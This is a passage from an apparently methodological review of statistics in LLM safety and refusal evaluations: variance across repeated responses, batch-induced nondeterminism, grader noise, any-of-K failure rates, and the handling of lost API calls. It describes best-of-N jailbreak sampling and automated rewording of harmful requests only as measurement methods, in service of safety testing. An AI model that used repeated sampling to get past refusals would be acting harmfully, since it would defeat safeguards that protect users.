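Larsen suggests that anyone limited to one response per prompt should acknowledge an error rate of about 8%. That is the chance of mislabelling an individual prompt, and the error in the overall refusal rate is much smaller because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. By Larsen's figures, a single response disagrees with the majority 7.6% of the time, so the within-prompt variance *W* is at most about 0.08. With 876 prompts and one response each, the standard error of the refusal rate on those prompts is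 below one percentage point.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, also found unstable decisions alongside fairly steady averages in a larger experiment. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures. For vulnerable models, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly. They recommend reporting stability across several responses as well as the average.

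Three responses per prompt is therefore a reasonable minimum for finding prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, for instance to choose prompts for a regression test. There is no particular reason to use three when estimating a refusal rate, because the value of repeats then depends on *V* and *W*.

### Reruns at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the random seed should make no difference, so Larsen's five seeds amount to five reruns of the same evaluation. Even so, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label, and Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text across the seeds only 17.6% of the time.

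The likely cause is that servers process several requests together in a batch to save time, and the size and make-up of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a very slightly different total. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and everything after that token can change too.

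*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found signs of this. It evaluated the same four model files twice, with one greedy response to each of 200 prompts. At most one response in 100 was identical across the two runs. Responses that differed typically shared their first 390 to 522 characters and then diverged, as one would expect if a single token had changed.

Two other studies counted how often such differences change the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests refusals of encoded prompts, reran the same models under the same conditions. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared graded answers after restarting the same server and, separately, after sending it the same requests in a different order.

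| Study | Difference between runs | Responses with identical text | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* | Plain rerun | 12% to 58% | 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts |
| *Exact on Paper* | Server restarted | 75% | 1.4% of graded outcomes |
| *Exact on Paper* | Requests reordered | 71% | 1.7% of graded outcomes |

Most changes in wording did not affect the verdict. The refusal figures are also closer to Larsen's than they first appear, because a change is less likely to show up in two runs than in five. A prompt whose label varies at all is about two to two and a half times as likely to show mixed labels in five runs as in two. On Larsen's five-run measure, 1.0% to 4.3% would become roughly 2% to 11%.

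Changes in individual verdicts mostly cancel out in the total. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the largest shift in the aggregate result between runs was 0.010. Small differences between models are less reliable. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the four models ranked in a different order when the evaluation was repeated. One of the two runs found 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses out of 200, and a few changed responses can reorder models that are this close.

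### From 63 candidate changes to 17

An apparent change in refusal can also come from the software that labels the responses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, shows how large this problem can be. Kadadekar sent the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions and compared the labels. The prompts included safety tests and, as a control for general changes in output, ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

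In the first experiment, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored records, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and labels on the ordinary questions in 0.14%. This difference initially suggested that batching disturbs refusals in particular, but a reviewer read 63 of the candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In the other 46, the automatic scorer had misjudged a harmless difference, such as a refusal in different words. Kadadekar's corrected estimate of the rate of real changes is about 0.16%. Only one person reviewed the cases, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

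The apparent focus on safety prompts also disappeared in a larger experiment with 15 models and 127,224 records, where safety labels changed about as often as the others. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. The best predictor of this rate was how often a model's text changed at all under batching (correlation 0.91), while the type of safety training did not detectably predict it. These counts come from automatic pattern matching without manual review, and if the scorer made as many mistakes as before, most of the changes would not be real.

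Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share a batch and found no overall effect, though the experiment could only have detected one of 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Of 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe behaviour. That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, but there were too few changes to show much about how often they happen.

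In a final experiment to test the mechanism, Kadadekar took 55 records that had changed before and reran them on vLLM, the open-source serving software that Larsen also used. With the standard settings, 22 of the 55 labels changed. No labels or text changed with a batch-invariant setting, which makes each response's arithmetic independent of the rest of the batch. *Exact on Paper* also found, on other tasks, that restarted and reordered runs matched token for token with the batch-invariant setting on.

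The rate of 22 out of 55 does not apply to ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose records that had changed before. It does show that batching caused those changes. All of the models were small, and Kadadekar warns against extending the results to very large models, clusters that split a model across many machines, or sampling at higher temperatures.

Larsen argues that the label changes at temperature 0 are real because the judge almost never gave identical text different labels (0.2% of cases for Llama). That check doesn't cover responses that say the same thing in different words, which is where Kadadekar's scorer went wrong. Some of the 5% to 12% may therefore be two wordings of the same refusal with different labels. A language model is presumably better than pattern matching at recognising paraphrases, but only a manual review of the changed pairs could show how much better.

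An evaluator running an open model can remove this source of variation by turning on batch-invariant computation. An evaluator using a commercial API usually can't, so a small *W* remains even at temperature 0. Kadadekar advises testing refusals under the serving conditions that users will meet. By that standard, removing the variation makes sense for comparing two versions of a model in the laboratory but could misrepresent how a deployed service behaves.

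The standard formulas assume that responses to a prompt are independent. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five runs of each problem in a single job, so they could not see the order in which the provider processed the requests. They point out that caching or gradual changes in the service would violate the assumption. Spreading repeats over several sessions could at least reveal such changes.

### When the grader changes its mind

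A language model used as a grader can also give different verdicts on the same item, because its output is randomly sampled. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool doesn't set a temperature for its grader, so the grader runs at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 runs on the same items, disagreement reached about 50% for some borderline ones, so their pass or fail verdicts were close to random.

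Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers and several sampling configurations. Even when the grader could choose only the most probable token at each step, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts on different runs. Users can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

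These seven items were chosen for their difficulty, so they show how unreliable a single verdict can be, not the effect on a whole evaluation. Broader measurements show less inconsistency. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 grader models, cites earlier work in which graders gave the same verdict on a second attempt more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety graders changed their preference between two responses even at temperature 0. It suggests that the two responses may be about equally safe by the grader's standards, and advises repeating and averaging the verdicts of such graders.

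Repeating the verdict and repeating the response do different things. Suppose that *W* is the sum of a part *W<sub>r</sub>* from the model's responses and a part *W<sub>g</sub>* from random errors by the grader. If the evaluator draws *K* responses and has each one graded *J* times, the contribution to the variance for one prompt is

$$\frac{W_r + W_g/J}{K}$$

Grading the same response again reduces only the variance from the grader, while sampling and grading a new response reduces the variance from both the grader and the model. Regrading is worthwhile if the grader is erratic and responses are expensive, as in long agent runs. But in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, five rounds of judging the saved responses from one run could not show that the models would rank differently in another run.

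Neither kind of repetition corrects a grader that is consistently wrong. Larsen's two judges disagreed on 10.9% of responses from the two models that both judges labelled, while a single response differed from the majority on 7.6% of prompts. Changing the judge can therefore alter more labels than repeated sampling would correct. Kadadekar's automatic scorer uses a fixed set of patterns, so it returns the same verdict every time, but it still mistook 46 paraphrases and similar cases for changes in behaviour.

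### Repeats or new questions

Most studies that have measured whether calls are more useful for repeating items or testing new ones use questions with checkable answers. Zhou and colleagues have the most complete data. They ran each programming problem five times under each of two versions of the instructions, and LeetCode, the website that supplied the problems, tested all 15,840 programs. On average, all five runs passed or all five failed for 79.7% of problems.

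Few problems had intermediate scores, so repeats had little to average out. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for similar problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable model. Adding new problems could have narrowed it more, which would have been useful because 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level.

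Zhou and colleagues also estimate that this conclusion would change, and repeated runs would become worthwhile, once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 calls. That estimate treats the number of runs as continuous. A whole second run becomes worthwhile only when a new problem costs as much as about seven calls. Five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 calls, which is plausible for problems that an expert has to write and check.

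*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar result for MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score (72.2% within subject categories and 7.7% between them). Differences in how particular models handled particular questions added 10.5%. The wording of the instructions contributed only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions.

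Messing compared ways to divide a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a plan that first added questions and, once those ran out, added new wordings. Repeats alone can't explain the upper end of that range, because even if they were worthless, having a third as many questions would increase the standard error by a factor of only √3, or about 1.7. The rest probably reflects the limited pool of questions. Once the better plan had used every question, no error from the choice of questions remained, and it could use further calls to average over wordings.

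In a safety example from the same work, Messing took 141 responses to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had three judge models rate them under different instructions and temperatures. The choice of judge was the largest source of variance, accounting for 43.8% of the variance of the mean. Disagreements between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%, and random variation between repeated calls for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls as the basic design. A design with eight repeats, five wordings and three judges took 120 times as many calls and reduced the error by only another 5%.

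Each item in Messing's analysis was a prompt together with one fixed response, and the repeated calls went to the judges. The experiment therefore measured how consistently judges rate the same text. It can't show how much a model's own answers vary, so it doesn't prove that repeats are useless in safety evaluations. Messing also dropped three cases in which the tested model had refused, which is reasonable in a study of judges, but a study of refusal rates would need to count them. Judge choice adds this much variance only if the aim is a result that holds across judges. If an evaluator uses one judge throughout, the results may be biased instead, and a confidence interval won't show that bias.

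Planning an evaluation like this requires estimates of the variances, and Qiu tested whether earlier results can supply them. The study covers related questions rather than repeats of the same question, but the two cases are similar. Among the template-based maths problems, about three quarters of the variation in success was between templates, so ten versions of one template gave little more information than one.

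Qiu used data from 15 of the original questions to predict how much the score would vary when 100 problems came from only ten templates. The predicted variation was 3.49 times that of a set with 100 different templates, and the measured variation was 3.52 times. The simple design-effect formula gave 2.77, which was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The real samples used a large part of a small pool, so the score on the 100-template set varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply.

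Qiu had similar success with SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Public results from ten earlier systems predicted the median effect for 119 others to within 3% in most of the designs tested. As an example of the effect, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Individual systems varied a good deal around the median, so Qiu recommends using the earlier results for planning, then estimating the effect again from the new results.

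For refusals, a developer that has kept the individual responses from earlier versions of a model could use them to estimate *V* and *W* before the next evaluation, and choose a repeat count from those estimates. A change in safety training could make the old estimates misleading, so a short pilot on the new version would be a sensible check.

### How far the results apply to refusals

Whether a model refuses an openly harmful request seems to be about as consistent across repeats as whether it solves a programming problem. Between 72% and 82% of Larsen's prompts received the same label in all 20 responses, while 79.7% of the programming problems in Zhou and colleagues' study had the same result in all five runs. Larsen's results had more opportunity to vary, with four times as many responses per prompt, three possible labels instead of two, and temperatures up to 1.0 instead of 0.3. The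 advice to spend calls on new prompts before repeats probably holds for openly harmful requests.

It's less likely to hold for requests on the borderline between harmless and harmful, which over-refusal tests are meant to cover. Zhou and colleagues warn that a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would gain more from repeats, and borderline requests are the equivalent for refusals. Prasad and Pal measured an instability of 53.0% in vulnerable models, which also suggests that responses vary a lot between repeats for some combinations of model and temperature.

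A refusal rate close to 100% doesn't show how useful repeats are either. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests may have about a 5% chance of complying with each one, in which case a repeat is worth as much as a new prompt. Or it may always comply with the same few, in which case repeats add no information. A pilot would show which case applies to a given model, but programming and knowledge scores can't.

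Refusal evaluations also have no answer key. LeetCode runs each program against its tests, and MMLU has a correct option for each question, so neither study had much grader noise. In a refusal evaluation, the estimate of *W* includes the grader's random errors, and the estimate of *V* includes any consistent errors it makes on particular prompts. An evaluator who finds a large *W* should read some of the prompts with mixed results before collecting more responses, since nearly three quarters of the apparent changes in Kadadekar's review were the scorer's mistakes.

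Larsen has released the code and data. The data have five responses per prompt at each of four temperatures, so they could be used to estimate *V* and *W* separately for each model and temperature and compare them directly with the programming results. The published agreement rates can't be used for this, because they don't show how refusal probabilities differ from prompt to prompt.

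## Rare failures and the chance of at least one

One to five responses per prompt are often enough to estimate an average refusal rate. Some evaluators instead want to know whether the model will eventually comply if a user keeps sending the same harmful request. Here a failure means a response that complies with a harmful prompt. When failures are rare, five responses to a prompt will usually contain none, even if the prompt can produce them.

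### At least one failure in *K* responses

Let *p* be the probability that a single response to a prompt is a failure. If responses are independent, the probability that *K* of them include no failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If *p* = 1%, five responses have a 4.9% chance of including at least one failure, and 100 responses have a 63% chance. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs 299 responses.

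Suppose a model has this 1% failure probability on each of 200 harmful prompts. Sampling one response per prompt estimates the average compliance rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough for many purposes. But even five responses per prompt would be expected to reveal a failure on only about ten of the prompts, although all 200 would eventually produce one if sampled enough times.

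A model that always complied with two of the 200 prompts and never with the rest would have the same 1% average, but its any-of-100 rate would be 1% instead of 63%. To get the rate for a whole set, the evaluator therefore has to apply the formula to each prompt's own probability and average the results.

### When no failures turn up

A run without failures still puts a limit on *p*. Suppose an evaluator collects *m* responses to a prompt and none is a failure. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

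$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean responses, *p* could still be as high as 3%. After five, the exact limit is 45%. The approximation gives 60%, and it is accurate only for about 20 responses or more.

Pooling prompts gives a much lower limit, but it applies to the average failure probability across those prompts. If 200 prompts with five responses each produce no failures, that average is below about 0.3%. The limit for any one prompt, taken alone, is still 45%.

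The rule of three gives a one-sided limit. The Clopper–Pearson interval is two-sided, so at the 95% level its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/*m*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculated such intervals at the 99% level and found that the lower limit is zero when no harmful response appears, so a run without harmful responses, however long, is compatible with a model that never fails.

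Some failures are too rare for plain repetition to be practical. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found requests for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, without any attempt to disguise the request. At a probability of one in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 responses to a single prompt. The paper instead uses importance sampling, in which the responses come from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often. The evaluator weights each response by how probable it is under the tested model relative to the second one. This method takes far fewer samples but requires the tested model's token probabilities.

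### Lost calls lower the any-of-*K* rate

A prompt with a 10% failure probability has a 41% chance of showing at least one failure in five responses, but only a 27% chance in three. If an evaluation schedules five calls for each such prompt and loses a random fifth of them to transport errors, the expected any-of-5 rate falls from 41% to 34%. The expected average compliance rate stays at 10%, provided that the evaluator leaves lost calls out of the denominator.

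That remedy doesn't work for the any-of-*K* rate, because its denominator is the number of prompts. If three of five calls return responses and all three are refusals, the prompt counts as having no failure, whether the file records the other two calls as nulls or wrongly as refusals. Recording nulls still helps, because the evaluator can count the actual responses to each prompt and then compare all prompts at the same *K*.

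To do this, imagine drawing *K* of a prompt's *m* valid responses at random. If *c* of the *m* are failures, the chance that the draw includes at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{K}}{\binom{m}{K}}$$

The any-of-3 estimate for a prompt is the fraction of possible draws of three valid responses that include at least one failure. If one of five valid responses is a failure, six of the ten possible draws include it, so the estimate is 0.6. A prompt with only three valid responses scores 1 if they include a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of these estimates across prompts is an unbiased any-of-3 rate as long as calls are lost at random. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses this estimator for tasks where an AI agent needs to succeed at least once.

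The method can't give an any-of-5 rate for a prompt with three valid responses. The evaluator has to repeat the failed calls or report the rate at a smaller *K*.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Directly measuring the share of prompts that fail at least once in 1,000 attempts takes 1,000 responses per prompt. Another method uses fewer responses to estimate how failure probabilities vary across prompts, then calculates the expected share for a larger number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that fitted a beta distribution to each problem's observed success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied a related method, the beta-binomial model, to harmful requests.

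1. Each prompt has its own failure probability *p*, which stays the same from one attempt to the next.
2. Across prompts, *p* follows a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If α is below 1, many prompts have probabilities close to zero.
3. The evaluator makes *m* attempts on each prompt and counts the failures, *c*. Averaging the binomial probability of *c* over the beta distribution gives

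$$P(c) = \binom{m}{c}\,\frac{B(c+\alpha,\; m-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

   where *B* is the beta function, a standard function available in statistical software.

4. The software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. It works with the counts and not the observed rates, so it doesn't treat a prompt with no failures in ten attempts as one that can never fail.
5. The fitted values give the any-of-*K* rate for any *K*:

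$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\;\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \;\approx\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

   where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to fractions.

Feng, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4 in one simulation. The average failure probability is then 9.1%, and the any-of-*K* rate is 41% for 10 attempts, 74% for 100 and 89% for 1,000. If every prompt had a 9.1% failure probability, the rate would be above 99.9% at 100 attempts. It rises much more slowly in the simulation because the prompts that have not yet failed mostly have very low failure probabilities.

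Their preferred version starts from the measured rate at *m* attempts and uses only α to extend it:

$$\text{any-of-}K \approx 1-(1-\text{any-of-}m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three automated ways of rewording requests, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the any-of-1,000 rate and compared the prediction with the measured rate. The 12 errors in the results average 1.66 percentage points, although the introduction gives 1.25.

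For comparison, they also put each request's observed failure rate straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This naive method had an average error of 12.04 points. It gives a request with no failures in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever failing, so its predictions are too low. In one case, the measured rate was 92.6%, the naive prediction was 77.2% and the beta-binomial prediction was 89.4%.

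The beta-binomial predictions also tended to be too low. Nine of the 12 were below the measured rate and two were above it. In the worst case, the prediction was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. A developer who uses this method to decide whether a model is safe enough should allow for the actual rate being higher than predicted.

The model can use a different number of attempts for each prompt, so an evaluator can enter the number of valid responses as the number of attempts and ignore the lost calls. When Feng, Liu and colleagues varied the number of attempts at random between prompts, the errors grew but remained well below those of the naive method. The average error also rose with fewer prompts, from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

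These results carry over only partly to an ordinary refusal evaluation, for two reasons. Each attempt used a new wording of the request as well as a new response, so the fitted values describe the whole procedure, not repeats of one fixed prompt. The beta distribution also gives every prompt a failure probability above zero, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a provider's filter blocks some requests every time, the real rate will level off below that. The paper describes an extension with a separate share of prompts that never fail, but a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

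*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that *m* responses per prompt determine only *m* features (moments) of the distribution of failure probabilities, while the any-of-*K* rate for a larger *K* also depends on other moments. With one response per prompt, for example, no number of prompts can distinguish the two models with a 1% average, even though their any-of-100 rates are 63% and 1%. Any prediction beyond *m* attempts depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution, so an evaluator should check it by sampling more responses to at least some of the prompts.

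### Does shallow sampling underestimate failures?

Some recent papers conclude that sampling each prompt only a few times makes models look safer than they are. Whether this is true depends on the rate. The table uses the refusal example from the statistics section, where the model complies with most prompts only 2% of the time.

| Responses per prompt | Expected average compliance rate | Any-of-*K* rate |
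| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 16.4% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 16.4% | 89.4% |

As *K* increases, the any-of-*K* rate (the chance of at least one failure in *K* responses) rises, but the expected average failure rate does not. The any-of-*K* rate is a different quantity at each *K*, and at *K* = 1 it equals the average, so testing with few responses per prompt does not bias the estimated failure probability downwards.

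When failures are rare, small samples mislead an evaluator who looks at prompts one at a time. The most likely result for each prompt is zero failures, balanced by an occasional failure rate that is far too high, so the evaluator will usually see too few failures. Averaging over many prompts mostly removes the problem, but with 200 prompts, one response per prompt and a 1% failure probability, there is still a 13% chance of seeing no failures.

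*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) compared shallow and deep sampling. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. The shallow test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

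Gemma and GPT-OSS scored nearly the same in the shallow test (0.978 and 0.989), but in the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow evaluation can hide large differences in how often models fail.

The two tests use different measures, however. The shallow score gives half credit when a model neither clearly refuses nor provides harmful content, while the failure rate counts such a response as a full failure. These responses made up 14.1% of Gemma's output. Applying the shallow scoring rule to the deep test's labels gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS.

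These scores are still well below the reported 0.978 and 0.989, and the number of responses can't explain the gap. The prompts, temperature and scoring rule are nominally the same, so both tests should give the same score on average. Sampling only three responses per prompt would give Gemma's score a standard error of at most about two points, but the gap is ten. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps how the scores were calculated.

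The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Counting unclear refusals as failures too raises the ratio to 11, and adding incoherent text lowers it to 2.5, because 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses were incoherent. Under this broadest definition, GPT-OSS failed less often at temperature 0.8 (about 3%) than at temperature 0 (about 8%), so a higher temperature doesn't always produce more failures.

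Broadwater converts the failure rates into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. The conversion needs only the average rate, which a shallow test can estimate too. It also assumes that users send requests like the 90 test prompts, nearly all of which would be unusual in ordinary traffic.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) reports results for the same four models on about 225 prompts. Its design and calibration results are the same as in the February paper, so it adds little independent evidence. With three responses per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of prompt–model pairs showed no failure. Three models failed 7% to 11% of the time, and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time.

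The April paper claims that shallow sampling "systematically underestimates" risk and describes failure estimates that start near zero and rise with more responses. An average over prompts should not behave that way, and 14.4% is not near zero. The reworded version of the February paper acknowledges that the averages are already above zero at one response and says only that they shift and settle as responses accumulate. The share of prompts with no observed failures, however, does have to fall with more sampling. Broadwater found that it fell for every model, as the any-of-*K* formula predicts.

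Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, measured the any-of-*K* rate for *K* from 1 to 5. They used JailbreakBench prompts, simple rule-based judges and four small models, including distilgpt2 and a version of Gemma. The rate rose with *K*, with the largest increases at small *K*, and they recommend three responses per prompt as a balance between compute and coverage.

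The evidence for three is weak. Each extra response adds less than the one before, because the prompts that fail easily have already failed, so the gains shrink even when most failures haven't yet appeared. In the table above, the rate rises by four points between three and five responses, then by another 62 points by 100. An experiment that stops at five can't show how much further the rate would rise. There were also few failures to analyse, with 16 successful prompts for distilgpt2 at *K* = 3 and four for Gemma. At Gemma's rate of about 2%, four successes imply roughly 200 prompts and a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%.

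### Grader errors add up

A grader that wrongly flags harmless responses as failures inflates an any-of-*K* rate more than an average. If it wrongly flags each response independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>K</sup>. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% false-positive rate, which would flag 39.5% of requests after 50 responses even if the model never failed. After 100 responses it would flag 63%.

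Their experiment shows how large the effect can be. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without changing the wording and collected 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the share of requests with at least one apparent success.

| Method of judging | One response | 100 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
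| Qwen3-30B as grader | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | Not reported | About 42% |

The refusal-phrase check counts any response without a listed phrase as a success, even incoherent text, which Nguyen and colleagues found among the responses. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model helped with every request or complied in most responses. If only 5% of responses lacked a refusal phrase, there would still be a 74% chance that all 50 requests had at least one such response.

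A rate of 5% is also compatible with the 0% result for one response per request because, by the rule of three, no successes in 50 responses is consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. The model grader's results are also consistent with each other. If all requests had the same probability of success, an any-of-100 rate of 50% would correspond to about 0.7% per response, and 50 single responses would contain no success 71% of the time.

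The graders didn't all judge the same material, so their results don't differ only because of judgement. A separate scoring model first chose one response for the classifier to evaluate, and some details of that selection are unclear in the paper. The manual review was one author's subjective estimate, but it suggests that many of the successes the model grader found were real.

A judge's false alarms can also distort predictions for large *K*. At 1,000 attempts, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 63% of requests on which the model never fails. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with rates based on the same judges' verdicts, so the 1.66-point error measures how well they predicted those verdicts. For one combination of rewording method and target model, the measured rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

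Failed grader calls have the same effect if the evaluator counts them as failures of the model. Broadwater's February paper had such a rule, but none of its 72,620 judgements triggered it. With 100 responses per prompt, the rule would have marked 63% of otherwise clean prompts as failed if 1% of grader calls had failed. It is safer to leave a response unscored when its grader call fails and judge it again.

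The formula for false alarms assumes they are independent. If a grader always misjudges the same kind of response to the same prompt, errors accumulate more slowly. Either way, people need to check the flagged responses, which can take little time when failures are rare. Suppose 50 prompts receive 100 responses each, the true failure probability is 0.1%, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of the other responses. The average failure rate would be one percentage point too high, while the any-of-100 rate would be 67% instead of 9.5%. The grader would flag only about 55 of the 5,000 responses, so one person could read them all. To find failures that a less sensitive grader had missed, that person would also have to read a sample of the unflagged responses.

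## What failed calls do to a refusal rate

Timeouts, rate limits and server errors also affect the average refusal rate, and the size of the effect depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose a run produces *R* refusals, *C* other responses and *M* nulls (records of calls that returned nothing). The table shows three ways to turn those counts into a percentage for two models with 1,000 scheduled calls each. Model A refuses 100 and complies with 900. Model B refuses 92 and complies with 828, and the other 80 calls are transport failures.

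| Formula | Treatment of nulls | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *R*/(*R* + *C*) | Leaves them out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| *R*/(*R* + *C* + *M*) | Treats them as non-refusals | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| (*R* + *M*)/(*R* + *C* + *M*) | Treats them as refusals | 10.0% | 17.2% |

Among calls that returned a response, models A and B refused at the same rate. Counting nulls as refusals creates a spurious difference of 7.2 percentage points. If the calls were independent, that difference would be 4.7 standard errors and would look like a solid finding.

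Each formula assumes something about the 80 lost calls. Leaving them out assumes that model B would have refused the same share of them as of the other calls. Of the remaining two formulas, one assumes that it would have refused none of them and the other that it would have refused all of them. Refusing all of them is hard to believe, because model B refused one in ten of the other calls.

The 9.2% figure is the share of scheduled calls that ended in a refusal, and the 17.2% figure is the share that ended without compliance. A customer might care about the second figure, but it combines the model's behaviour with the reliability of the connection, which may be the evaluator's own. A compliance rate can have the same problem. Model B complied with 82.8% of scheduled calls, and a reader who assumes that the rest were refusals will wrongly conclude that it refused 17.2% of them.

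A fixed denominator can be reasonable in other kinds of test. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals, system errors and missing items as incorrect, so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. This makes sense because a missing answer is not a correct one, whatever the reason. A refusal evaluation has no equivalent neutral score for nulls. Treating them as refusals makes a model with a bad connection look safer on harmful prompts and more over-cautious on harmless ones.

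Failed calls can be numerous and unevenly spread across models. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that presents problems both formally and as prose, Kimi K3 lost 157 of 600 calls to transport failures, while several other models lost none. Counting those failures as refusals would give Kimi K3 a refusal rate of 26% even if it never refused.

### When leaving out nulls is safe

Whether *R*/(*R* + *C*) is right depends on why the calls failed. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. His best-known condition is that the data are "missing at random", which is easy to misread. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) explain in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that the chance of the particular pattern of gaps that occurred must not depend on the missing values, given the observed data.

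That condition alone does not justify *R*/(*R* + *C*). For inference based on repeated sampling, which includes ordinary confidence intervals, Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random". Statisticians now call the two conditions together missing completely at random. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a simpler definition, that every case has the same probability of being missing.

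A general outage comes close to this. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measured how often 23 models took unsanctioned actions, lost about 6% of its samples. The researchers scanned the error messages and traced over 95% of them to outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch an API key. The errors also came in bursts during which every new run failed. Most of the lost runs had therefore probably stopped before the model wrote anything, in which case its behaviour could not have affected which runs were lost.

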